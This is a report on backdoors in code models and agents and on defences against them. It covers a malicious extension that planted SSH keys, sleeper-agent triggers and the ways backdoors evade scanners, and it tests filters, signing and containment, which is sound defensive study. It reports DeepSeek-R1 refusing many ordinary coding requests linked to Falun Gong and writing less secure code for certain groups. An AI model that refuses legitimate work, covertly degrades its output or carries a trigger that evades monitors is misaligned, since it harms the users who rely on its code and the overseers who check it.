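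Two obstacles limited the damage. The login key works only if the machine accepts remote logins, and a programming error often stopped the extension from enabling them on Macs. Cursor also said that enabling them requires administrator rights, which the extension lacks on most Mac and Windows machines. But Mynavi News' *Claude Codeを装う悪意ある拡張機能がCursorで配布、SSHバックドア設置を試みる* (2026) reports that the malware still installed the key and its own restart scripts, and sent information about the machine. Removing the extension can leave those scripts behind.

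Cursor said no more than 5,000 users were affected, though this is not a count of the machines the attacker entered. It shut down and rebuilt its marketplace, according to CNA's *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension*. Microsoft found no malicious copies in its own extension marketplace and said Anthropic's systems had not been breached, according to Mynavi News's summary of Microsoft's analysis.

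In 2025, a developer lost 500,000 US dollars in cryptocurrency after installing an earlier fake extension in Cursor, according to SC Media's *Fake Visual Studio Code extension for Cursor led to $500K theft*. The extension copied the description and logo of a genuine tool for the Solidity programming language and ranked above it in search results.

Attackers go after these tools because a developer's machine often holds source code and credentials for other systems. The consultancy Thoughtworks cites research by the security company Wiz on TeamPCP, a group that attacked the security scanner Trivy and the model gateway LiteLLM. In each case, someone used the stolen credentials within hours. An attack through a backdoored model takes much longer, because the attacker has to train the model, persuade people to adopt it and wait for the trigger.

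### Suspicious behaviour in released models

There is much less evidence that attackers have put backdoors in the weights of released models. Microsoft had seen no attacker use Lazarus, according to Help Net Security, and Semgrep knew of no public evidence that anyone had deliberately poisoned a widely used open model.

Kevin Kirkwood of Exabeam told ITPro that the Lazarus research justifies preparation but its framing "gets ahead of the evidence". He is right about the evidence, but some cases could have gone unnoticed because a backdoored model's flaws can look like ordinary programming mistakes.

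A model can also react to particular words as though it had a backdoor, even if nobody meant to give it one. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from a Chinese company, on 50 programming tasks. The researchers added irrelevant details about who the code was for, such as a financial institution in Taiwan. They ran each task five times with each of 121 wordings, which produced 30,250 responses. They ran the raw model themselves, so filters in DeepSeek's app could not have affected the results.

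Without the extra details, 19% of the responses were vulnerable, compared with 27.2% when the prompt said that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but it is 43%, or about eight more vulnerable responses in every 100. Most of the vulnerable code in the Tibet test would therefore probably have appeared without any mention of Tibet. Backdoors in laboratory experiments, by contrast, often produce their payload more than 90% of the time.

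The statistics leave some doubt about individual phrases. Each wording had 250 responses, so the comparison is between 68 vulnerable programs and about 48. With 120 wordings compared against the baseline, about six would pass the usual 5% significance test by chance. CrowdStrike reports that several wordings had significant effects but doesn't say whether it corrected for making so many comparisons. The overall pattern seems less likely to be due to chance, because mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong all made the code less secure. A language model scored the responses, and it identified vulnerable code correctly in 91% of the 85 cases that a person also scored.

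In a follow-up test, the researchers asked the model for a website for a Uyghur community. It produced a working site whose administration page was open to anyone. They repeated the request several times and found severe vulnerabilities every time. The code for a football fan club website also had flaws, but they were much less severe.

DeepSeek-R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans. In some cases it planned the program in detail in its reasoning and then declined to help. Because the tests used no outside filter, CrowdStrike concludes that the refusals come from the model's weights.

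DeepSeek plausibly trained the model to avoid certain subjects, since Chinese law requires AI services to follow official values. That doesn't show that the company trained it to write insecure code, which CrowdStrike considers unlikely. CrowdStrike tentatively suggests that political training led the model to associate these groups with something negative, and that the association also affected the code it writes. Research on emergent misalignment has found similar side effects, in which training a model on one narrow kind of behaviour changes how it behaves elsewhere.

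The press coverage was less careful. VentureBeat's *DeepSeek injects 50% more security bugs when prompted with Chinese political triggers* describes the refusals as a kill switch "designed to abort execution on sensitive topics", and the word "injects" makes the insecure code sound deliberate too. The tests compare the model's responses to differently worded prompts, so they can show that a phrase affects security but not why. Deliberate training or an unintended side effect could produce the same code, and telling them apart would probably require DeepSeek's training data or internal records.

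## Detecting and removing backdoors

A defender can look for a backdoor in the training data, in the model's inputs and outputs, or in the model itself, but seldom has access to all three. A company that trains a model has the data. A customer of a commercial service sees only the inputs and outputs. A team that downloads an open checkpoint can run any test on the weights, but publishers rarely include the training data.

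In the multi-target attack, the victim is the team that downloads the backdoored checkpoint and fine-tunes it on its own examples, which the attacker never touched. Li and colleagues point out that detectors that search fine-tuning data for triggers therefore don't apply to their attack. A team could check all its examples, correctly conclude that they are clean, and still end up with a backdoored tool.

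### Spectral signatures in training data

Companies that collect code from strangers do have poisoned data to find, and spectral signatures are the usual way to look for it. The method comes from research on image models. A model trained on poisoned data learns to react strongly to the trigger, because the trigger alone decides the answer. Its internal representations of the poisoned examples may therefore all shift in the same direction. To find that direction, the defender takes these steps:

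1. Train a model on the untrusted data.
2. Record the model's internal vector $R(x_j)$ for each example $x_j$, and subtract the average vector $\bar R$.
3. Find the direction $v$ along which the resulting vectors vary most.
4. Score each example by how far it lies from the average along $v$:

$$\tau_j = \big((R(x_j)-\bar R)\cdot v\big)^2$$

5. Remove the examples with the highest scores and train again.

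Suppose 95 clean examples lie at 0 along $v$ and five poisoned ones lie at 4. The average is 0.2, so each clean example scores 0.04 and each poisoned one 14.44. The method fails if the model's representations vary more with something other than the trigger, such as the length of the function. In that case, $v$ will follow length, and the highest scores will go to unusually long or short functions.

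Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, looked for spectral signature settings that work better on code. They varied the number of directions (from 1 to 50), the model that supplies the vectors, and the share of data to remove. They tested 28 settings on three kinds of trigger at three poisoning rates. The poisoned models described Python functions in words, and the payload was a fixed, reassuring sentence. Without a defence, every attack succeeded 100% of the time.

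The usual settings use ten directions and remove a share of the training data equal to 1.5 times the poisoning rate. With these settings, filtering stopped all three attacks at a 1% poisoning rate. The table shows attack success after filtering and retraining at the higher rates.

| Trigger | Share poisoned | Usual settings | Best settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 5% | 98.25% | 28.07% |
| Fixed | 10% | 100% | 42.11% |
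| Randomly generated dead code | 5% | 100% | 4.29% |
| Randomly generated dead code | 10% | 100% | 99.02% |
| Names fitted to each input | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Names fitted to each input | 10% | 38.95% | 13.68% |

Le and colleagues report that the usual settings were not the best in six of the nine attacks, and that the best settings reduced attack success by an average of 41.67 percentage points. Their table shows a difference in only five attacks, and the average improvement over all nine is about 28 points. They also chose the best settings by measuring attack success, which a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't do, so the last column is closer to an upper limit than to an expected result.

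Le and colleagues advise using many directions against a low poisoning rate and few against a high one. The evidence for using many at a low rate is strong. At a 1% rate, settings with at least ten directions left an average attack success rate of 10.80%, compared with 97.80% for settings with three or fewer. At 5% and 10%, the averages differ by only 6.4 and 1.5 points, well within the study's reported uncertainty. A defender also has to guess the poisoning rate. Le and colleagues suggest treating it as high if a model scores far better on the untrusted data than published results would predict.

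Le and colleagues' results for fitted names contradict those in the AFRAIDOOR study. At the same 5% rate, fitted names mostly survived filtering in the AFRAIDOOR study and a fixed trigger mostly didn't, but here the fitted names failed completely and the fixed trigger survived. Le and colleagues suggest that a varied trigger needs more surviving examples to work, which is plausible but doesn't explain why the fixed trigger did so much better in their tests. Either study alone is therefore a weak basis for choosing a filter.

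The method also produces false alarms because it removes a fixed share of the data, however much is poisoned. If 1% of the examples are poisoned and the defender removes 10%, at least nine in ten of the discarded examples are clean. With a clean dataset, such as that of a team fine-tuning a downloaded model, every discarded example is a false alarm. Quality fell only slightly, though. At the best settings, the descriptions scored within about one BLEU point of those from an unpoisoned model.

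In a smaller test on Qwen2.5-Coder, a newer model with 1.5 billion parameters, the tuned settings halved the attack success rate for two triggers but did not change it for the fixed trigger. All the success rates in this test are multiples of one eighth, which suggests the test used very few inputs.

### Tracing a bad suggestion to its source

If a filter misses poisoned data, someone may later notice the model writing insecure code. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) presents CodeTracer, which starts from a report of such code and is designed to find the fine-tuning files that caused the flaw. It is meant for companies that still have their fine-tuning data.

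First, a language model writes a structured summary of what makes the completion unsafe, ignoring details such as variable names. A second model compares the unsafe code with every function in the training data and keeps the 500 most similar files. The language model then checks each of those files for the same unsafe logic. Because the search scores each function separately, an attacker can't easily hide an unsafe function in a long, otherwise harmless file.

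Gao and colleagues mixed a small number of poisoned files, usually 20, into 80,000 clean Python files and fine-tuned CodeGen on the result. They tested eight attacks, including TrojanPuzzle and three versions of CodeBreaker, each with three kinds of vulnerability. The detection tool CodeTracer missed at most about 3% of the poisoned files. Removing the files it found lowered attack success rates from 17–89% to at most 3%. Each case took about 47 seconds and cost US$0.33. Two further attacks, designed with full knowledge of CodeTracer, raised its miss rate to only 5% and 2%.

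The paper's false positive rate of 0.00 is rounded. CodeTracer wrongly flagged between 25 and 72 clean files per test, so in tests with 20 poisoned files, the false alarms outnumbered them. Losing 72 of 80,000 files does no harm to retraining, but the false alarms are a serious problem if the company wants to find out who planted the flaw, because most of the flagged files would belong to innocent people.

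Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* raises the related doubt that a low false alarm rate means little unless the clean files include enough code with the three vulnerabilities. These vulnerabilities, such as switching off certificate checks in web requests, are common in ordinary code. CodeTracer detects unsafe logic but can't tell whether someone added it on purpose, so it can't distinguish a careless programmer's file from an attacker's. A company with many files that are vulnerable by accident could get far more false alarms.

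Another objection in the article is that GPT-4.1 both writes the summary and judges the files. Gao and colleagues partly answer this with tests of five other language models, including one from the Llama family, in which the miss rate never exceeded 4%.

CodeTracer assumes that the pre-trained model was clean. If the backdoor came with the checkpoint, no file in the team's data caused it, but some harmless files may well contain similar code. The tool might then attribute the backdoor to the wrong people and leave it in place.

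### Checks on what goes in and comes out

Someone who can't inspect the training data can still check each request for triggers. ONION, a simple filter, removes words that make a sentence less fluent. Li and colleagues designed their word triggers to get past ONION, but they don't report testing them against it. Filters of this kind are also unlikely to catch a trigger that reads naturally.

Semantic Consensus Decoding, a defence by Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), doesn't need to recognise the trigger. They developed it for Verilog, a language for describing computer chips, where a flaw that reaches the factory is very expensive or impossible to fix. They argue that attackers will nearly always put the trigger in words that don't affect what the chip does. For example, in the request "an efficient 4-bit shift register with asynchronous reset", changing "4-bit" would change the circuit and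 probably fail a test, but "efficient" could be a trigger without anyone noticing.

A small language model therefore reduces each request to its functional requirements, in this case "4-bit shift register with asynchronous reset". The main model then predicts every token twice, once from the full request and once from the reduced one. If the two predictions are similar, the full request can safely guide the output. If they differ sharply, the extra words are probably the cause, so the method shifts towards the prediction from the reduced request.

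Yang and colleagues tested the method against three attacks on three models with about 7 billion parameters each. Average attack success fell from 89% to 2.16% on one benchmark and 1.39% on another. In a false alarm, the method would suppress useful details, but the share of programs that passed their tests didn't fall noticeably and sometimes rose.

The method can't be expected to stop a trigger in the functional requirements, such as a rare combination of bit width and reset type. Yang and colleagues consider such triggers impractical because few users would type them by chance, but an attacker who can submit the request can include one deliberately. The defence also requires access to the model's token probabilities, so it won't work with a service that returns only finished text. Its results should be relevant to the two word triggers in the 2023 multi-target attack, since one of the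 three attacks it stopped also used a rare word. The dead-code triggers differ because their input is a program rather than a list of requirements.

The payload in the Verilog experiments was a hidden register that copies the circuit's input, and the circuit still passes every functional test. Ordinary tests are more useful against the edits in the 2023 attack. For translation, a team can run the original and translated programs on the same inputs and compare the results, which should expose a missing statement or a changed operator if the inputs exercise the affected code. Repair and text-to-code tasks are harder to check because there is no correct program to compare with.

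Li and colleagues recommend static analysis, automated testing with unusual inputs, and structural comparison of a translation with its source, but they didn't test any of these. Gao and colleagues ran CodeQL, a static analysis tool, on poisoned training files. It missed about half of the files from three attacks, 83% from a fourth, and all of the files from the other four. Some of those attacks hide the insecure code in comments, so a tool that misses the training file may still catch the flaw when the model writes it as live code.

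A defect detector outputs only a label, so there is no code to test. Li and colleagues suggest combining several detectors built on different pre-trained models. Suppose three independent detectors each catch 80% of flaws, and a trigger makes one of them output "safe". A majority vote then catches a flaw only if both of the others do, which happens 64% of the time, compared with about 90% without the trigger. The backdoored detector alone would catch none of the triggered flaws. Rejecting code if any detector flags it would catch 96% of them, but if each detector also wrongly flagged 20% of safe functions, this rule would reject 49% of safe functions.

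A guardrail can check an agent's tool calls before the harness runs them. *SilentCall* (2026) notes that guardrails need neither the weights nor the training data. It also cites work where two common guardrail products failed to stop an agent from leaking data through disguised retrieval calls. The guardrails Boisvert and colleagues tried on their poisoned agents did no better. Malicious calls can be hard to detect because a single call to fetch or send something often looks like normal work.

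### Removing parts of the model

A team that has a model's weights can try to damage any backdoor before fine-tuning, even without knowing whether one exists. Li and colleagues tried two ways of doing this on a PLBART model they had backdoored themselves.

Pruning removes neurons that are less active on clean inputs, because these may belong to the backdoor. The researchers ran clean code through the model, ranked the neurons in one layer near the end of the decoder by their activity, and removed the less active half. Re-initialisation replaces the weights in the model's last layers with random ones and relies on fine-tuning to relearn what the old weights did.

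The table gives attack success for some of the seven triggers, counting only the attacked statement in the translation rows.

| Attack on PLBART | No defence | Pruning | Re-initialisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java to C#, insertion | 94.10% | 87.70% | 0% |
| Java to C#, deletion | 61.29% | 57.80% | 69.56% |
| Java to C#, operator change | 64.67% | 51.14% | 0% |
| Defect detection, label "true" | 99.49% | 89.12% | 98.62% |
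| Defect detection, label "false" | 100% | 90.19% | 82.91% |

Pruning weakened most of the attacks but removed none. It worked best against operator changes in short repairs, where attack success fell from 36.77% to 13.58%. A team that pruned the model still wouldn't know from doing so that it had a backdoor.

Re-initialisation eliminated insertion attacks on every dataset and operator-change attacks on all but one, where 4.53% still succeeded. It had little effect on deletion attacks. Li and colleagues suspect that the final layers store the ability to write the attacker's additions, which deleting a statement does not require. The deletion figures may also be too high, since a model with damaged layers garbles more code and a garbled statement can count as deleted.

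This uneven result could mislead someone defending against a multi-target attack. A defender who knew only about the insertion trigger would see its success rate drop to zero and could reasonably conclude that the model was safe, even though the deletion and label triggers still worked.

The paper makes the performance loss from re-initialisation seem clearer than it is. It reports that exact match fell from 66.70% to 56.90% for Java to C# and from 66.00% to 55.90% for C# to Java, a loss of about ten points. Those starting figures belong to the backdoored CodeT5, but the table of attack results concerns PLBART, which started at 64.60% and 65.20%. The benefit was therefore measured on one model and the loss apparently on another. A ten-point loss would defeat the purpose of downloading a pre-trained model, but PLBART's actual loss may have been larger or smaller. The paper gives no clean performance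 for the pruned model.

Later research helps to explain why pruning quiet neurons is unreliable. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied backdoors that make a language model switch to another language, using sparse autoencoders to break the model's internal activity into separate features. Some features detected triggered prompts almost perfectly, but disabling them rarely stopped the language switch. Other features, in the main stream of information that passes from layer to layer, did control it. Finding the components that react to a trigger therefore doesn't tell a defender what to remove, because those components may not cause the behaviour.

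Retraining a model can do less damage than pruning it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes targeted latent adversarial training, which improved backdoor removal in the tested models without knowledge of the trigger.

### Reconstructing the trigger

Trigger inversion tries to work out the trigger from the model's behaviour. It suits a tool with a fixed set of labels. The defender takes some clean examples and, for each label $k$, searches for a short piece of text $t$ that pushes as many of them as possible towards that label:

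$$\min_t\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D'}\,\ell\big(f(I(x,t)),\,k\big)$$

Here $D'$ is the set of clean examples, $f$ the model, $I(x,t)$ an example with $t$ inserted, and $\ell$ the loss for giving any answer other than $k$. Ordinary labels should be hard to force this way. If one label is much easier to force than the others, the defender suspects a backdoor and treats the text that forced it as an approximation of the trigger. The defender can then train the model to give the right answer when that text is present, which is called unlearning.

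EliBadCode, from the 2024 paper that describes renamed identifiers as the more serious threat, applies trigger inversion to code models. In *Securing Code Understanding*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) call it the best existing detector for such models. They also found that models trained on clean data have triggers similar to those in backdoored models, so an inverted trigger does not prove an attack.

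Models can also learn backdoors that nobody planted, called natural backdoors. If a certain variable name appears mostly in vulnerable functions, a defect detector may learn to rely on the name, and inserting it elsewhere can then change the label. Chen and colleagues searched for natural backdoors in 44 combinations of model, task and target, with models from CodeBERT to GPT-3.5, and found that they were common. They were weaker than deliberate backdoors, but the inputs that triggered them were harder to separate from clean inputs inside the model. They also carried over to other models trained on the same data, so an attacker could find one in a public model and use it against a private one.

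Nobody planted these triggers, so it is debatable whether to call them backdoors, as it is for the triggers that PELICAN finds. Chen and colleagues argue that these triggers differ from adversarial examples because they come from real patterns in the data. A team that uses a detector to keep out flawed code should want to remove them whether or not someone planted them. But a hub deciding whether to ban a publisher needs to know if a trigger was planted, and inversion alone doesn't show this.

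Chen and colleagues found that unlearning was the only defence they tested that reliably reduced natural backdoors, and it works only on triggers that a search has found. Their scanner, ScanNBT, finds a more varied set of triggers than EliBadCode, with about the same success rate for each trigger.

The seven-trigger attack should be difficult to detect by trigger inversion, though nobody seems to have tried. In defect detection, its triggers can force either label, so neither would stand out as unusually easy to force. The defender could instead flag any label that is easier to force than a fixed threshold, but natural backdoors would then cause false alarms. The three code edits present another difficulty because their output depends on the input, so there is no single target to search for. LMSanitator, a defence Wei and colleagues built for text models, avoids part of the problem by searching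 for the attacker's fixed output vectors rather than the triggers.

### Microsoft's scanner for language models

In February 2026, Microsoft described a scanner for open-weight language models that needs no information about the trigger or the payload. It uses three signals:

- **Attention and output.** A model normally relates the words of a prompt to one another. When a trigger is present, the backdoored model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest. If the payload is a fixed sentence, the output also becomes much less random.
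- **Leaked training data.** Language models memorise some of their training examples, and backdoored models are especially likely to reproduce the poisoned ones.
- **Inexact triggers.** Part of a trigger, or a corrupted version of it, often activates the backdoor too. In some models a single token is enough.

The scanner prompts the model with only the special markers from its chat template and collects the output. It picks out suspicious pieces of text from these samples, scores each one using the three signals, and returns a ranked list of possible triggers. This requires running the model but not training it. Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters.

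According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models, a scanner with a true false alarm rate of 20% would still raise no false alarms about one time in 18. Among six models that write insecure code when triggered, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all. Such models are harder to scan because the payload is different every time, and they matter most for programming.

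Two of the signals may be weaker than they appear. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* tested the leak on a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in Harry Potter rather than a fixed string. Only one of 512 samples was related to the backdoor, and that sample wouldn't have activated it. The paper's own method ranked it second, between two meaningless strings of numbers.

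Evidence is mixed on whether inexact triggers activate backdoors. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the original trigger could activate a backdoor, regardless of their position in the prompt. But adversarial training made Hubinger and colleagues' sleeper agents respond more precisely to their triggers, and an attacker could train for the same effect.

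The scanner works on GPT-like models, so it doesn't cover PLBART or CodeT5. Microsoft also warns that it may miss some kinds of trigger and recommends using it alongside other defences.

Defenders can also watch for a backdoor activating, without reconstructing its trigger. One way is to use a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that probes on sleeper agents distinguished triggered inputs from normal ones with an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a randomly chosen triggered input scored higher than a randomly chosen normal one more than 99% of the time. The probes were tested on backdoors that researchers had implanted themselves, and the result may not hold for other model families or against an attacker who trains the model to evade the probe.

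### Comparing weights with the declared base

Most models on a hub name the model they are based on. A defender can download that base from its original publisher and subtract one set of weights from the other:

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{download}} - W_{\text{base}}$$

The expected difference depends on what the publisher claims to have done. An unchanged copy should show zero difference everywhere, and a quantised copy should show small rounding errors throughout. A merged LoRA adapter should change only certain matrices, and each change should have the low-rank structure of the product $BA$. An unexplained change to a few neurons, such as a Lazarus edit, would stand out in all three cases.

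Full fine-tuning changes nearly every weight, so comparing a model's weights with the original's shows only that someone trained the model. The 2023 attack trains the model this way, and an attacker could truthfully advertise the result as a version with extra training. If the attacker published the base model, there is no clean original to compare it with.

Some researchers try to identify the trigger from the model's weights. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a way to rank every token in the vocabulary using a fine-tuned checkpoint's weights, without running the model. In 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors, the top-ranked token came from the trigger. The tests used two small models, and the method succeeded in 0 of 16 cases against an attacker who knew about it. In eight models where the study reports how evasion affected the backdoor, the backdoor still worked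 every time.

Without a reference, a scanner may be unable to rule out a backdoor. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested such a scanner on three backdoored and five clean models. The scanner labelled clean models "suspicious" because it found anomalies it could neither explain nor connect to a harmful action. A company that got this result for most of its downloads would soon ignore it.

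*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) studies differences between a model and its fine-tuned version, using two test backdoors with very different payloads. One makes the model repeat a hostile sentence, and the other makes it answer normally but mention whales. A code model that omits one line from a translation is more like the second, since most of its output is still correct.

### Which defences face which attacks

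Defences have been tested least on models that contain several triggers. *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) found that triggers can coexist in a language model without weakening one another, and proposed retraining selected parts of the model to remove them. Gao and colleagues put poisoned files from up to four attacks in one training set, and CodeTracer missed at most 2% of the files responsible for a bad completion. However, all the attacks involved the same type of vulnerability. Only the 2023 trials of pruning and re-initialisation tested a defence against triggers with different effects on different programming tasks.

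In the table, "untested" means that none of the studies discussed here covers the combination.

| Defence | Poisoned task data | Downloaded model, one trigger | Several triggers in one model | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | Results vary with trigger, poisoning rate and settings | Can't help, as the user's data is clean | Can't help with a downloaded model; untested on mixed data | Untested |
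| CodeTracer | Misses up to about 3% of files | Can't help, as the user's data is clean | Misses up to 2% with one shared vulnerability; untested with different payloads | Untested |
| Semantic Consensus Decoding | Cuts success from 89% to about 2% on hardware code | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Static analysis | CodeQL misses 47% to 100% of poisoned files | Untested | Proposed in 2023, untested | Untested |
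| Voting by several detectors | Untested | Untested | Proposed in 2023, untested | Untested |
| Pruning | Untested | Untested | Weakens most of the 2023 triggers, removes none | Untested |
| Re-initialisation | Untested | Untested | Removes insertion, leaves deletion and labels | Untested |
| Trigger inversion | Finds triggers, including natural ones | Untested on task-agnostic code backdoors | Untested | Untested |
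| Microsoft's scanner | Untested on code-model datasets | Finds 36 of 41 poisoned language models | Untested | Untested |
| Reading or comparing weights | Untested | 14 of 14 triggers found, but 0 of 16 against an informed attacker | Untested | Finds 91.4% of Lazarus edits, with 9.7% false alarms |
| Guardrails on tool calls | Not applicable | Not applicable | Untested | Failed to stop data leaks in other kinds of agent |

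## Provenance checks and limits on what a model may do

Syros and colleagues point out that no established procedure exists for certifying that a downloaded checkpoint is free of backdoors. A team can still check who published the file and whether anyone has changed it since. It can also limit the harm the model could do.

### What a signature proves

A publisher signs a model with a private key, which they keep secret, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from an industry coalition, describes the process. The publisher takes the first three steps and the user takes the rest:

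1. Compute a hash of every file in the model, including the weights, configuration and tokenizer.
2. List the hashes in a manifest.
3. Sign the manifest and publish the signature next to the model.
4. Check that the signature is valid and comes from a publisher the user trusts.
5. Compute the hashes of the downloaded files and compare them with the manifest.
6. Load the model only if they all match.

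The publisher of files $f_1, \dots, f_n$ signs $M = (H(f_1), \dots, H(f_n))$, where $H$ is the hash function. A user who downloads $f'_1, \dots, f'_n$ accepts them if the signature on $M$ is valid and $H(f'_i) = H(f_i)$ for every $i$.

Suppose an intruder breaks into a hub and makes a Lazarus edit to a signed checkpoint. The edit alters only a few neurons, but it changes the file's hash, so verification fails. But the intruder could then sign the altered file with their own key, and that signature would be valid, so the check works only if the user has specified whose signature to expect.

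A malicious publisher can sign a backdoored model, and verification will succeed because nobody has changed the file since its release. The 2023 multi-target attack assumes a publisher like this. A signature ties the model to an identity, which users can stop trusting once someone finds the backdoor. Losing that trust threatens an established company far more than a person with a throwaway account. An attacker can also exploit someone else's good reputation, as the Miasma attacker did by using a real contributor's account.

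An honest publisher may unknowingly sign a model that an outsider has backdoored by poisoning the training data. This can happen even if nobody has compromised the training infrastructure, because poisoned documents can enter a training set through ordinary web collection. Google (2025) therefore made too strong a claim when it announced the first stable version of a signing library and wrote that signing guarantees that users can trust a model if the training infrastructure is trustworthy.

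### Who signs and who checks

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes OMS, the main standard for signing models. One OMS signature can cover all of a model's files. Publishers can sign with their own keys or with Sigstore, a service that ties a signature to a login identity and records it in a public log. Publishers who use Sigstore have no long-term key for an attacker to steal.

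Many publishers sign only some of a model's files. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) notes that the signature often doesn't cover templates and configuration files. A check that covers only the weights would miss an altered chat template like the one Fogel and colleagues used. Signing and verifying the whole release would catch it.

Adoption is uneven:

- NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. It signs them just before publication, so the signature can't reveal a change that someone made between training and that step. CoSAI recommends signing as early as possible for this reason.
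- IBM's *Signature verification* explains how to check the company's Granite models, but calls the feature experimental.
- OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) names Google's Kaggle as another hub that has integrated the standard.
- Hugging Face lets publishers sign commits, according to its guide *Signing commits with GPG*. This proves who made a change to a repository. The security menu in Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* also lists malware scanning, but not model signing.

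The developer of modelvet, a tool that checks downloaded models, calls model signatures "essentially unadopted on Hugging Face today". This is one developer's impression, not a count.

Companies that run models on their own servers often don't check signatures either. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) examines KServe, a widely used program for running models on groups of servers. KServe usually downloads the weights after the servers' automatic security checks have finished, so the weights aren't checked unless users verify the signatures manually. Kliukovkin proposes verifying models during the download. In his tests, hashing a model while it downloaded added less than 0.1% to delivery time, compared with up to 53% for a separate check afterwards.

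### Quantised copies

A developer's signature covers the original weights, so it doesn't apply to the quantised copies that people usually run on their own computers. Whoever makes a copy can sign it, but Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, point out that a dishonest quantiser's signature is as valid as an honest one's. To confirm that a copy came from the original weights, a user has to repeat the quantisation and get exactly the same file.

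Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. None recorded everything needed to reproduce its GGUF files, although the source files were available for 148. One reason is that the GGUF format has no field for the compiler and machine settings, which can affect how numbers are rounded.

A file can sometimes be reproduced even when records are missing. In a trial on four repositories, Liu and Tsai recreated seven of eight quantised files exactly, after working out two settings that the publishers had left out. They also found a compiler setting that produced identical files on all the machines they tested. It worsened the model's text predictions by only 0.06% on a standard measure, so quantisers could adopt it with little loss of quality.

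Repeating the quantisation would reveal a backdoor added while making the copy. It wouldn't reveal one already in the original weights, because a faithful copy of a backdoored model is also reproducible.

### Records of base models, data and training

A bill of materials lists the components of a product. In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published the minimum contents of a bill of materials for AI systems. They include a hash of the model, the model it was derived from, the training methods, and the hash and origin of each dataset.

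A defender with a complete and truthful record could find the declared base model and compare its weights with those of the downloaded model. If someone later discovered a backdoor in the base model, a company could use its records to identify every tool built on that model, whatever the tools were called. This may be the most useful thing about these records, since fine-tuning often leaves part of a backdoor in place.

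A defender could use the dataset's hash to confirm that the data offered for inspection is the data the publisher listed, then scan it for poisoned examples. The training record would show what kind of change to expect in the weights. A defender could in principle repeat the training, but this would cost too much for most large models, and small rounding differences could still produce different weights.

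An attacker can falsify a model's provenance record or leave out important details, such as the poisoned examples. Sharif notes in a draft for an internet standard that the two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, record a model's ancestry without any cryptographic verification. CoSAI recommends signed statements about how a model was made, but a signature only identifies who made a statement, which can still be false.

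Most publishers provide much less information than the G7 list covers. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that 29.6% of 1.92 million models on Hugging Face named a base model and 7.1% named their training datasets. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face Models*, generated bills of materials for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. About 39% of these named a dataset. The share is probably higher because publishers document popular models better.

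The bills' average completeness score of 54.31 out of 100 overstates their usefulness. Every model received 20 points for basic fields such as a serial number, while the part describing training data, limitations and evaluation was on average only 19.51% complete. The score also counts any filled field as complete, even if the information in it is false.

### Limiting what an agent can do

Containment means assuming that a model may have a backdoor and limiting what it can damage. After the Lazarus research, Microsoft recommended four limits for agents, according to Help Net Security: minimal permissions, isolated execution, restricted outbound network traffic and human approval for high-impact tool calls. The article cites no tests of these measures against backdoored agents. The table therefore shows what each measure should do, given what the payload needs to work.

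| Payload | Minimal permissions | Isolated execution | Restricted network | Human approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting project files | Doesn't stop it if the agent may edit the files | Protects the originals if the agent works on a copy | Doesn't stop it | Stops it if the person recognises the command |
| Sending out code or credentials | Protects only what the agent can't read | Protects only what is outside the sandbox | Stops it, except through permitted sites | Stops it if the person recognises the command |
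| Giving the attacker remote control | Limits what the attacker can do | Confines the attacker to the sandbox | Stops connections to the attacker's server | Stops it if the person recognises the command |
| Adding a subtle flaw to committed code | Doesn't stop it | Doesn't stop it | Doesn't stop it | Doesn't stop it |
| Labelling flawed code "safe" | Doesn't stop it | Doesn't stop it | Doesn't stop it | Doesn't stop it |

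An agent that fixes bugs in one project needs to read and edit that project, but it rarely needs the developer's cloud credentials, so the developer should not give it access to them. Running the agent in a sandbox, such as a virtual machine with a temporary copy of the project, protects the rest of the computer as long as the isolation holds, but the source code and any passwords in that copy are still exposed.

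Network restrictions work best as a short list of permitted sites. Such a list would stop a Lazarus payload from downloading a script from the attacker's server. But coding agents often need access to a code-hosting site or a package registry, and an attacker may be able to use either one to host the script or receive stolen data.

A backdoored agent's summary can leave out the malicious command, so a harness that asks a person for approval has to display the command itself. Even then, a command to install a malicious package can look routine. People who approve dozens of commands a day may also stop reading them.

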